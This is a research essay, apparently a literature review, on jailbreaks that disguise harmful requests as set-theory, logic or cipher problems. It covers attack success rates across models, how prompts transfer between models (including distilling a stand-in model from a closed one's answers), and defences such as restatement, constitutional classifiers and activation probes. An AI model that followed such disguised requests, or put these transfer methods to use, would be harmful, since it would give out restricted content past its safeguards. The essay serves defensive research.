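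The formula at the start of this section would predict roughly this result. Claude can easily read a simple cipher with or without thinking, so thinking can only affect whether it complies. It can read a harder cipher only with thinking, which therefore makes a harmful answer possible. Zaremba and colleagues saw a hint of the same effect in some of their tests, where a little extra thinking at first raised the attacker's success rate. They suggest that the model needs a minimum amount of computation to follow what the attacker wants.

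Set theory is unlikely to produce the same curve, because most current models can follow Dana's exercise without much thought, whereas a layered cipher is laborious to decode. If a model already understands nearly all the problems, thinking can't make it understand many more, so any change in the success rate has to come from its willingness to answer.

Model size is an equally poor guide to vulnerability, because a larger model can be more or less vulnerable than a smaller relative depending on where the attack enters. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant thoughts into models' reasoning. When asked to judge such a thought, the models could usually tell that it was irrelevant, and larger models were better at this. But when the same thought appeared in their own reasoning, they tended to continue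 it, and the larger models recovered less well from short irrelevant thoughts. When the inserted text was a harmful request, the smallest models gave the fewest harmful answers. For the distilled R1 models, this trend reversed when the attack came in the user's message.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a test that sends the same requests, reformulated as formal problems, to one model before and after reasoning training, and with thinking on and off. Zhang and colleagues sent the same reformulations to eight models, and attacks on the GPT-5 models had some of the lowest success rates. But no two of the eight models differ only in their reasoning training, so the results can't isolate its effect.

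The experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could start from the Qwen model behind s1.1-7B and train three copies of it:

- one on the 1,000 worked problems,
- one on the same problems with only the final answers, to measure the effect of fine-tuning as such, and
- one on the worked problems plus the 50 safety examples.

All four models would then get each harmful request in plain words, as a formal problem, and as an ordinary prose rewrite of about the same length. They would also get a harmless counterpart to each formal problem, such as Dana's exercise about a dinner that isn't a secret. A helper model would write every version once, so the models would all see the same text, and people would check the judge's labels separately for each version.

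The copy with safety examples is there because of a ceiling. The copy trained only on worked problems would probably answer about 80% of the plain requests, as s1.1-7B did, which leaves little room for mathematics to make things worse. The original model and the copy with safety examples should both refuse about 95% of plain requests. If they differ on formal problems, general willingness to comply is a less likely reason. (The safety examples might themselves teach the model to resist formal problems, so the comparison could understate the harm done by reasoning training.)

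Researchers could test the effect of thinking by sending the same prompts to a Qwen3 model with thinking switched on and off, and then with thinking limited to 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. They would need to score the thinking and the final answer separately, since a model might reveal the harmful information in its thinking and then refuse in its answer.

HarmBench's 400 textual requests would be enough to detect a moderate effect. If each model faced different requests, researchers would need about 385 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success rate from 50% to 60%. They would probably need fewer here because all the models face the same requests.

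The harmless twins would show why the rate of harmful answers had changed. Suppose the original model solves 60% of the twins and gives harmful answers to 30% of the harmful problems, which is half of those it can presumably follow. The copy with reasoning and safety training gives harmful answers to 45%. If the copy solves 90% of the twins, it still answers half of the harmful problems it can follow, so its greater ability explains the whole increase. If it still solves only 60%, it answers three quarters of the harmful problems it can follow, so the training has weakened its refusals for formal problems even though it refuses plain requests as often as before.

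## How well the framings carry over from one model to another

Suppose the caterer for Dana's party also has an assistant, made by a different company, with the family's plans and the same instruction to keep the venue secret. Dana's exercise about the two sets has already got the boathouse out of the family's assistant. There are three ways she might use that success on the caterer's:

- She pastes in the same exercise, word for word. If it works again, that is identical-prompt transfer.
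- She has her helper model write a fresh exercise of the same type. If that works, the method has transferred, though the prompt hasn't.
- She tries an exercise, reads the reply, and keeps changing the wording until the assistant names the venue. This is an adaptive attack.

Only identical-prompt transfer is transfer in the strict sense. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, define it by a condition on a single prompt p:

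p transfers ⟺ c(f₁(p)) and c(f₂(p))

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two models, and c is true if the judge labels the response harmful. An adaptive attack can succeed on both models with quite different prompts, in which case it may be exploiting a separate weakness in each.

If a prompt developed on an open model works unchanged on a closed one, an attacker can refine it privately and send the closed model a single message. An attacker who has to adapt the prompt will send the closed model a run of failed attempts, which its developer may notice.

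The main experiments differ in whether every model received the same prompts. For MathPrompt, Bethany and colleagues had GPT-4o write one set of 120 problems and gave that set to every target. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of encodings, a single helper model wrote the problems for all eight models, with settings meant to make it produce the same text each time. Both studies therefore used identical prompts, but they report only how many problems worked on each model, not which ones. HauntAttack's results show at least that its method works on eleven reasoning models. RACE adapts to each target, whose replies shape the rest of the conversation, and the full version of the game-based attack is also adaptive.

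### How many problems must have worked twice

Two success rates put limits on the overlap between them. If a share a of the problems works on one model and a share b works on another, then

a + b − 1 ≤ share that works on both ≤ the smaller of a and b

MathPrompt succeeded with 102 of its 120 problems on GPT-4o and 105 on Claude 3 Haiku, so at least 87 must have worked on both. The lowest count was 79, for both Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash with its default filters. Even for this pair, between 38 and 79 of the problems must have worked on both models. The judge's errors make these figures imprecise, but identical problems clearly carried over between different companies' models in 2024.

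The limits on overlap are less informative for newer models. On HarmBench, the set theory framing worked for 44 of 159 requests on GPT-5 and 107 on Gemini 3 Flash, so there may be no overlap at all. On JailbreakBench, it worked for 52 and 69 of 100 requests, so at least 21 worked on both models. Zhang and colleagues have made their results public, so someone could probably count the actual overlap.

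Researchers have measured strict transfer directly for other attacks. Xu and colleagues built prompts on one model and sent them to others. The best method, which gets the target to continue from a compliant opening, succeeded about 43% of the time on average. Two other attacks, including one that disguises requests as code, had the most even success across models, so the method that works on the most models does not necessarily produce the prompts that transfer best.

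*Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models via Semantic Triggers* (2026) tested an attack built on ordinary reasoning questions, which makes it more like embedding. Altered commonsense questions developed on Qwen2.5-Max succeeded 91% of the time on R1, and those developed on R1 succeeded 90% of the time on Qwen2.5-Max. Transfer between Qwen2.5-Max and OpenAI's o4-mini was much more limited, which the researchers attributed to OpenAI's stronger safety training.

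### Newer models are not always safer

MathPrompt succeeded more often against OpenAI's newer models. Its attack success rate was 66.7% for GPT-4-0613 and 67.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, but 77.5% for GPT-4o mini and 85.0% for GPT-4o. Among Anthropic's models, the newest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a lower rate (69.2%) than Claude 3 Haiku (87.5%) and Claude 3 Sonnet (75.8%), though Claude 3 Opus had the lowest (65.8%).

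The two trends aren't quite opposites, because Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are small, medium and large models of one generation. The closest comparison by age is between Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the newer model did better by eight questions out of 120, which could easily be chance. The 21-question gap between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o is harder to dismiss as chance, but GPT-4o had also written the problems, and a model may find its own phrasing easier to follow. That can't fully explain GPT-4o's result, since Haiku's rate was even higher.

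Zhang and colleagues later tested several newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. These are the attack success rates for plain requests and two of the reformulations:

| Model | Plain, HarmBench | Set theory, HarmBench | Quantum mechanics, HarmBench | Set theory, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 22.0% | 44.7% | 21.4% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.4% | 59.1% | 44.7% | 71.0% |
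| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 60.4% | 50.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.9% | 24.5% | 14.5% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 56.6% | 50.9% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.4% | 65.4% | 49.7% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 67.3% | 59.1% | 69.0% |

This time OpenAI's newer models resisted much better. On HarmBench, the success rate of the set-theory framing fell from 60.4% on GPT-4o mini to 24.5% on GPT-5 Mini, its nearest successor, and 27.7% on GPT-5.

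Part of GPT-5's advantage may come from a filter that OpenAI runs in front of it, which blocks some requests about biology and about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons before the model sees them. But set theory worked on 52 more HarmBench requests with GPT-4o mini than with GPT-5. To explain that whole gap, the filter would have to have blocked 52 requests that would otherwise have succeeded, a third of a collection that also covers malware, disinformation and hate speech. Zhang and colleagues describe the filter only for GPT-5, yet the attack's success rate was even lower on GPT-5 Mini. Better safety training therefore more likely explains most of the drop.

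The GPT-5 models' resistance is far from complete. On JailbreakBench, the set theory encoding raised GPT-5's attack success rate from 5% to 52%, within seven points of Vicuna's. Every model was more vulnerable to this encoding on JailbreakBench than on HarmBench, but the gap was largest for the two GPT-5 models. Their resistance seems to depend a good deal on what the request is about.

Google's models show no such improvement. From Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, the set-theory encoding worked on three more requests on HarmBench and nine fewer on JailbreakBench. On HarmBench, the newer model also answered 16.4% of the plain requests, up from 4.4%, so the encoding added less (51 percentage points, down from 61). Gemini 3 Flash seems to have weaker safeguards overall, rather than a particular weakness to mathematical framings.

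### Why a weak model can look safe

Vicuna-13B, a 2023 model fine-tuned on users' conversations without explicit safety training, answered more plain HarmBench requests than any other model in the table. Yet the set theory framing worked on it less often than on Claude, Llama, GPT-4o mini or either Gemini.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Vicuna often couldn't follow the mathematics. A formal jailbreak succeeds when the model can follow the problem and its safety training doesn't cover requests in that form. Vicuna has the weakest safeguards and GPT-5 the most mathematical ability, but the highest success rates belong to models in between, which can follow a set-theory problem but haven't learned to refuse a harmful one.

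Vicuna looks safe partly because Zhang and colleagues' judge had only two labels, jailbreak and refusal. If an assistant given Dana's exercise mixed up the sets and rambled about restaurants, the judge would label its answer a refusal.

The researchers inferred from Vicuna's low rates that it was confused, but they didn't measure this. Its 44.7% rate could equally mean that it understood nearly all the problems and gave harmful answers to about half of them.

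Success rates fell by about half when the problems were encoded in quantum mechanics instead of set theory, from 44.7% to 21.4% for Vicuna and from 27.7% to 13.2% for GPT-5. Vicuna may have failed to understand the problems, since a model that struggles with sets should struggle more with quantum states. The notation is unlikely to have defeated GPT-5, which may instead have recognised the revealing labels that this encoding leaves in. Since either explanation could produce the same drop, we can't distinguish a weak model from a careful one from success rates alone. Testing the models on harmless versions of the same problems would help.

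Transfer is also lopsided, because a problem that works on a strong model may be too hard for a weak one to understand. Cai and colleagues tested transfer from strong models to weak ones by sending 30,000 jailbreak prompts made for three large models to six small ones, which had 125 million to about 1 billion parameters. Transfer rates varied, but the small models gave unsafe answers often enough to distinguish jailbreak prompts from harmless ones. The researchers propose using such models as an early warning for a large one. However, the three attacks they tested don't turn requests into formal problems, and a small model that can't solve such a problem won't give the unsafe answer that would serve as a warning.

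### Do similar models share weaknesses?

When two models can both follow a problem, some other factor must determine whether it works as a jailbreak on both. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) argue in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that jailbreaks carry over when models represent text in similar ways. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters.

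To measure similarity, they gave every model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its internal state at the end of each one, four fifths of the way through its layers. For each instruction they then listed the 100 others whose states were closest. One model might place a request for a cake recipe near requests for soup and bread, and another might place it near requests about birthdays. The similarity of two models is the overlap between all their lists:

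similarity = (neighbour pairs in both models' lists) ÷ (neighbour pairs in either model's lists)

If two models share an average of 50 neighbours out of 100, the similarity is 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. The method compares only which instructions are near each other, so it works on models with internal states of different sizes. The instructions are harmless so that refusals don't affect the measurement.

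To measure transfer, the researchers applied 33 jailbreaks to StrongREJECT's 313 requests and sampled ten responses to each of the 10,329 prompts from every model. A prompt's strength on the source model was its average StrongREJECT score there. It counted as a success on the target if the best of the ten responses scored at least 0.5. They then calculated how well strength on the source predicts success on the target:

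AUROC = probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed

A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. They averaged the two directions for each pair of models.

The AUROC measures how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts whether it works on the target, not the share of prompts that transfer. If only three of the 10,329 prompts worked on the target, and they were the three strongest on the source, the AUROC would still be 1.

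Jailbreaks tended to transfer better between more similar models. No highly similar pair had poor transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. In a talk on the work, Angell (2026) said that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer. The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these, giving fifteen pairs, and three of the six were 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Models from one family tend to share training data and safety training as well as representations, so the correlation doesn't establish which of these affects transfer.

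### Making one model resemble another

To get beyond correlation, Angell and colleagues changed how similar the models were by training a student model to imitate a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the student's own refusals of harmful instructions so that it would keep refusing them. They did this for three teacher-student pairs from different families. The similarity between Gemma-2 27B and its student, Qwen-2.5 14B, rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which corresponds to sharing about 59 neighbours out of 100 instead of 44.

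In all three pairs, the prompts that were strong on the student after distillation did better on the teacher than those that were strong before it. The first version of the paper called this a causal effect of similarity, while the abstract of the conference version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, says that distillation "systematically increases transfer". The later, more cautious wording seems right for the fixed set of 33 jailbreaks. The teacher never changed, so every prompt worked on it exactly as well after distillation as before. Distillation changed only which prompts counted as strong on the student.

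Suppose ten prompts are strong on the student and four of them also work on the teacher, for a transfer rate of 40%. If the student then learns to resist three of the six that never worked on the teacher, seven strong prompts remain and the rate rises to 4 ÷ 7, or 57%, even though no new prompt works on the teacher. In his talk, Angell described a similar case, in which a role-play jailbreak worked very well on Qwen-2.5 7B but not on Llama 3.1 8B. After training on Llama's answers, Qwen largely resisted it too.

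A second test avoids much of this difficulty. The researchers used the students' internals to create new adversarial suffixes, strings of text that stop a model from refusing, and compared suffixes made on a student before and after it had imitated the teacher. The later ones transferred better in all three pairs. An attacker could therefore build a better stand-in for a closed model by collecting its answers to harmless questions. (For suffixes in general, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* links transfer to how far a suffix pushes the model's state away from the refusal direction, and finds only a weak link with how similar the prompts are.)

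*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks which directly alter a language model's internal state can work on that model but fail on others, whose states are organised differently. A set-theory problem is text, which every model receives in the same form, and this may also help it transfer.

### Personas, ciphers and formal problems

The idea that jailbreaks transfer because models share representations fitted some jailbreaks much better than others. Persona prompts transferred far more often than ciphers, which *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* attributes to ciphers exploiting quirks of individual models.

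A simpler possibility is that many of the 20 models couldn't read the ciphers. In an example from Angell's talk, removing the vowels from a request left the model with only a rough idea of the subject, and it gave a harmless answer about something related. Similarly, an assistant asked "whr s my prty" might reply with advice on finding parties.

The 33 jailbreaks include no set theory or formal logic, so we have to guess how well those framings carry over. They look strange, like a cipher, but a capable model can read them without a key. At least 87 of MathPrompt's 120 problems worked on both GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, which suggests that, among models able to follow them, these framings don't depend on one model's quirks.

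### When only the random seed differs

Even models with the same training data can differ in which prompts jailbreak them. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 25 recipes for pre-training data. For each recipe, they used three 1-billion-parameter models whose pre-training differed only in the random seed. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. They sampled 20 responses from each model to each of more than 3,000 jailbreak prompts and measured how often the model failed to refuse.

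| What differed between the two models | Correlation of non-refusal rates across prompts |
|---|---|
| Order of the safety examples | 0.984 |
| Pre-training seed as well | 0.811 |
| Pre-training data as well | 0.779 |

Changing the pre-training seed accounted for most of the loss in transfer between models. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on a second model in 67% of pairs when both came from the same pre-training run, but in only 27% when the second came from a run with a new seed.

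The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model still worked about 93% as often on another trained on the same data with a new seed. A strong jailbreak will therefore probably work on a related model, but the strongest one is much less certain to remain the strongest. The models are tiny by current standards, and the measure counts any coherent answer that isn't a refusal, even a useless one.

On HarmBench, set theory did better than formal logic on four of the eight models Zhang and colleagues tested and worse on the other four. Some of those differences may be accidents of a particular training run, and a new version of the same model could reverse them, so claims about which formal encoding is "best" call for caution.

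Even if each prompt transfers poorly, an attacker who keeps trying different encodings can still have a high success rate, without knowing in advance which one works best. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues tried eleven disguises, including set theory and formal logic, on two small models that accept images as well as text. With the best safety filter in place, the average disguise worked on 17% to 20% of requests. But different disguises worked on different requests, so 66% of requests succeeded in at least one disguise on one model, and 82% on the other.

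### Current frontier models

The newest models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of encodings were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Broader jailbreak tests give some idea of how well later models resist. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* covers fifteen proprietary models. Depending on the model, single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time, and attacks over several turns succeeded 7.89% to 88.30% of the time. The two rates were 2.19% and 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 2.74% and 24.68% for GPT-5.4.

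Those figures combine many kinds of attack, so they can't be read as rates for mathematical or logical reformulation. They do show that one kind of test predicts another poorly. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning rose by more than 54 points when the attacks ran over several turns, while the rates for all three Amazon Nova models fell. Grok's multi-turn rate was almost 45 points lower with reasoning switched on, the opposite of what happened when Yang switched on thinking in the Qwen3 models.

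*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing reformulation on frontier models. It rewrites harmful tasks from an existing safety benchmark in literary and other humanities styles, keeping each task's aim the same. This tests whether models still refuse after a change of form, but not whether they refuse mathematical versions, where a model has to work through a formal problem before the harmful content appears.

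## Recovering the intent behind a formal problem

To keep the venue secret, the family's assistant would have to work out what Dana's exercise is about before deciding whether to solve it. This is harder than spotting a forbidden subject, because the exercise mentions only bookings and seats. The assistant also has to avoid refusing harmless requests, since the caterer may need the same exercise solved, and most people who send a model a page of set theory just want help with the mathematics.

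A developer can look for the intent in four places:

| Where | What there is to find in Dana's case | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming prompt | An exercise about bookings and seats | Nothing in it mentions a party |
| Model's reasoning | The step that identifies the boathouse | The reasoning may never connect the boathouse with the secret |
| Finished answer | "The boathouse" | Dana can ask for the answer in disguise |
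| Account's history | Her plain question ten minutes earlier, and three failed exercises | She may succeed first time, or use a new account |

In their survey, Xu and colleagues sort defences into five types, according to whether they act on the incoming prompt, the system prompt, the model's weights, the answer as it is generated, or the finished answer. None of the five covers an account's earlier conversations. They also note that defences that don't change the weights often require more computation each time someone uses the model, because they need extra passes or extra models.

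### Translating the problem back

In their comparison of encodings, Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called inverse semantic mapping. Before the symbolic problem reaches the target model, a moderator model translates it into a request in ordinary language, which should be close to the attacker's original. A standard safety classifier, such as Llama Guard, then checks the translation. The researchers call the defence conceptual and did not test it. They leave its feasibility, overhead and resistance to attackers who adapt to it for later work.

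Suppose Dana sends her exercise in symbols and asks for the x that has properties B and F. The moderator might translate this as "Which place in town has a private booking on Saturday evening and seats forty people?" The translation is correct, but the classifier would probably let it through. To catch Dana, the moderator would also have to check the family's plans and consider who is asking. It could then write "Dana wants to know the venue of her party", which the classifier could block.

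The prompt alone may not contain enough information to recover the sender's intent. If the caterer sent the same exercise, D would have to return the same translation. A moderator could probably still handle many published reformulations because they tend to name their subject in plain English.

### What happened when researchers built one

Some of the same researchers have since tested a similar design. In *Blind, Not Weak*, the study of eleven disguises, Zhang and colleagues had the target model restate each request in a sentence or two without answering it. A classifier checked the restatement, and if the restatement passed, the target answered the original request. In a stricter version, the classifier also checked the text before it was restated, and blocked the request if either looked harmful.

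These are the results for one of the two targets, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with two of the five classifiers:

| Defence | Harmful requests that got through in at least one disguise | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 25.8% |
| WildGuard | 77% | 48.2% |
| WildGuard, restatement checked | 68% | 62.3% |
| WildGuard, both texts checked | 43% | 83.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, restatement checked | 78% | 33.2% |
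| Llama Guard 3, both texts checked | 49% | 35.5% |

Restating the request sharply reduced the individual success rates of the set theory and formal logic disguises. The overall success rates stayed high because an attacker needs only one disguise to work, and requests wrapped in program code or scattered over a grid in an image still got through. Restating made Llama Guard 3 less effective. It blocked 94% of the original code-wrapped requests, but only 21% after the target had turned them into prose.

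The refusal rate on harmless prompts is high, but it may overstate the problem for mathematics. Half of the harmless prompts were images, and these accounted for nearly all of the extra refusals that restating caused with WildGuard. On harmless text, restating lowered refusals from 79% to 68%. However, these prompts came from a collection chosen to sound alarming, so we don't know how often such a system would refuse a student's homework. Restating also required 2.2 times as many calls to the target and 1.9 times the running time.

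*SAID* (2025) replaces the classifier with the target model's own refusals. The model lists the intents it finds in a prompt, the system sends each one back with a short safety reminder, and a refusal of any of them blocks the whole prompt. This is cautious, but the false alarms add up. If the model wrongly refuses a harmless intent with probability q, and does so independently for each of k intents, the chance of blocking a harmless prompt is

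1 − (1 − q)^k

With q at 2% and five intents, that is about 10%.

### Having the model decode before it answers

A developer can also have the model decode a request before responding to it. Bin Safi (2026) tested this in *Recoverable but Unused* on harmful requests written in Arabic and Hindi with Latin letters, and in English with digits in place of some letters. The model first rewrote each request in the language's normal script, then received the rewritten version as the request. Refusals rose in eleven of fifteen combinations of model and spelling. The best result was for Gemma-3-4B on Hindi, where the refusal rate rose from 34% to 86%, compared with 100% for requests originally written in the normal script.

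The improvement tended to be larger when the model decoded the text more accurately, with a correlation of 0.62 across the fifteen combinations. When a model misread the dangerous word as a harmless one, it answered the harmless question.

I would not assume the same gain for formal problems, because Dana's exercise has several correct decodings, while respelled text has one. The models also failed differently on respelled text. Qwen3-4B could pick out the meaning of 78.5% of the respelled Arabic requests in a multiple-choice test, but refused only 5% of them. Across the ten models in the study, when respelling stopped a model from refusing, it usually wrote off-topic text instead, and only 1.0% of all responses contained specific harmful content. By contrast, a model that solves a set-theory problem and illustrates it with real instructions has already used the request's meaning, so reasoning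 about policy, as in deliberative alignment, might help more than another round of decoding.

### Flagging dense notation

Flagging prompts with an unusually high density of mathematical symbols would take much less computation, but nearly all such prompts are harmless. Zhang and colleagues also mention this idea as untested.

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day. Of these, 50,000 are harmless prompts full of notation, and 100 are harmful requests rewritten as mathematics. The share of flagged prompts that are harmful is

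(harmful prompts × share caught) ÷ (harmful prompts × share caught + harmless prompts × share wrongly flagged)

If the filter flags 95% of the 100 harmful prompts and 80% of the 50,000 harmless ones, it catches 95 attacks but also flags 40,000 harmless prompts from mathematicians, students and engineers. Only about one flag in 420 is correct. A far better filter that wrongly flags just 1% of the harmless prompts would still raise 500 false alarms while catching the same 95 attacks.

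Symbols are also a poor sign of danger. Adding notation to a readable request did little to get it past safeguards, and RACE's commonsense tasks worked slightly better than its symbolic ones. Dana's original exercise has no symbols. Dense notation might still help decide which prompts deserve a closer look, because a false alarm would use some computing time but the student would still get an answer.

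### Checking the finished answer

An answer has to be concrete to be useful, which makes it easier to check. The family wouldn't need to understand any set theory to block every reply that names the boathouse. If users can see the model's reasoning, the check has to cover that too.

Dana could respond by asking for the answer as a riddle. Cunningham and colleagues found that people testing Anthropic's earlier classifiers did much the same by having the model replace chemical names with innocent words. Some replies made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt, so Anthropic's newer classifier evaluates each reply together with the conversation before it.

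Disguising the answer tends to make it worse. The researchers applied two attacks that break up the request and disguise the reply to difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The jailbreak tax, as defined earlier, was therefore about 56% and 34% of the model's normal accuracy. The gap between the two is concerning because someone may find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

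Checking answers also takes longer than checking prompts, since the model has to write an answer first. Cai and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 caught only 71.6% of one attack's prompts when it read only the prompts. As a compromise, they had small models draft replies for the guard to inspect, which took 97% less time than waiting for Llama 3 70B to answer. All three approaches correctly classified 98% of harmless prompts.

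### Anthropic's classifiers

The most extensive evidence on classifiers comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. They started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of each. They then added variants of these examples using translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. The answer classifier updates its score with every token, so it can stop a reply partway through.

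An early version of the classifiers withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to find one jailbreak that would work on all ten test questions, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of attacks in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. Refusals rose more noticeably for harmless chemistry questions.

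On a sample of the human testers' prompts, adding a prompt classifier cut the attack success rate from 14% with the model's own safety training alone to 2%, and adding an answer classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. But the answer classifier did better than the prompt classifier on attacks that used techniques left out of the training data. We would expect this if a new disguise changes the prompt more than the answer.

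By 2026 the cost had fallen a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
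| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe in the last system is a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% to a separate classifier, and the system averages the two scores. Anthropic measured the 0.05% over a month of real traffic, without enforcing the system's decisions.

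The savings are clear, but the gain in security is less certain. A single vulnerability in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate as high as 28 per million, which is above the oldest system's measured rate of about 19 per million.

A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate for a small group of users. If 1% of queries were about chemistry and all the refusals fell on them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of chemistry queries were refused. The constitutions in these tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower range of subjects than HarmBench's. Attacks on the 2025 system included ciphers and requests rewritten by language models, but the published results don't give separate success rates for set theory or formal logic.

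### What a weaker filter can't catch

There is also a theoretical reason not to rely on a prompt filter alone. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some harmful prompts can get past every filter of a certain kind. Their main theorem assumes that

- the filter can send the model test prompts during training, but can't inspect its weights or internal states,
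- the filter runs much faster than the model,
- the filter must accept nearly all innocent prompts, of which there are very many, and
- time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers. A standard one takes a number r, squares it t times in a row, and keeps the remainder after division by n:

r^(2^t) mod n

With r = 2, n = 35 and t = 5, the successive remainders are 4, 16, 11, 16 and 11. Whoever made the puzzle knows that 35 = 5 × 7, so they can replace the exponent 2⁵ = 32 with its remainder after division by (5 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 24. That remainder is 8, and 2⁸ = 256 also leaves 11 when divided by 35. With a huge n and t, this shortcut is still quick, but the repeated squaring can take hours.

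An attacker could encode a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not, then hide the puzzle in innocent-looking text. The theorem is that for any large supply of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter of this kind can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

The theorem doesn't show that this is true of every model. The model in the proof searches its input for hidden puzzles and follows what it finds, which the researchers accept may be contrived. Unlike a time-lock puzzle, a set-theory exercise may also be something a capable filter can read quickly. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that filters must fail on formal problems.

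It also leaves several defences open. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm in an answer is easy to recognise. Their impossibility result for outputs concerns answers whose harm is hard to judge, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers, and not answers like "The boathouse".

The main theorem doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, though the researchers ask why anyone who had such a filter would still need the untrusted model. (They also prove that much stronger prompt filters can fail, but those proofs need a model that cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key.)

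The theorem also does not cover a filter that reads the model's internal activations, as Anthropic's probe does. For a 27-billion-parameter model, such a probe would need only about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe may work better on the answer than on the prompt, because the harmfulness signal for requests disguised as code rose only after the model began to answer.

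### Looking at the account's history

An attacker usually fails many times before succeeding, and the failed attempts leave a record. If each ordinary message has a 0.05% chance of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others, a user has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of triggering three or more in a hundred messages. Three alarms in that many messages would therefore be a good reason to look more closely at Dana's account, even if each exercise looked innocent.

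False alarms aren't independent, because a chemist will keep asking about chemistry. A developer who suspended accounts after three alarms would suspend many chemists. Account history also gives little protection against a prompt that someone perfected on another model and sends only once. Methods that track the direction of a conversation, such as TRACE, could in principle track an account across several conversations, but there seems to be no published test of this for formal problems.

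### Training on reformulated requests

The most direct remedy would be to include harmful requests written in set theory and formal logic in the model's safety training. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this and measured the effect on ordinary mathematics. *SafeMath* (2026) comes closest. It deals with word problems that have unsafe content, and reports that its interventions led models to produce less gibberish and more correct answers, though its accuracy figures exclude the gibberish. Since it doesn't test harmful requests rewritten as mathematics, it doesn't show whether a model would learn to recognise them.

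In other safety training, the fifty-example repair and RealSafe left mathematical ability intact, but refusal training without suitable harmless examples made a Llama 3 model refuse almost all GSM8K problems. Training a model on harmful set-theory prompts without enough harmless ones could plausibly make it refuse to help with a student's homework.

A useful test would be to train a model on harmful problems in set theory, each paired with a harmless one of the same form, and then try it on problems in formal logic. Researchers would also need to count refusals on ordinary math benchmarks such as MATH, because a model that had only learned to refuse problems with quantifiers would pass the safety test.
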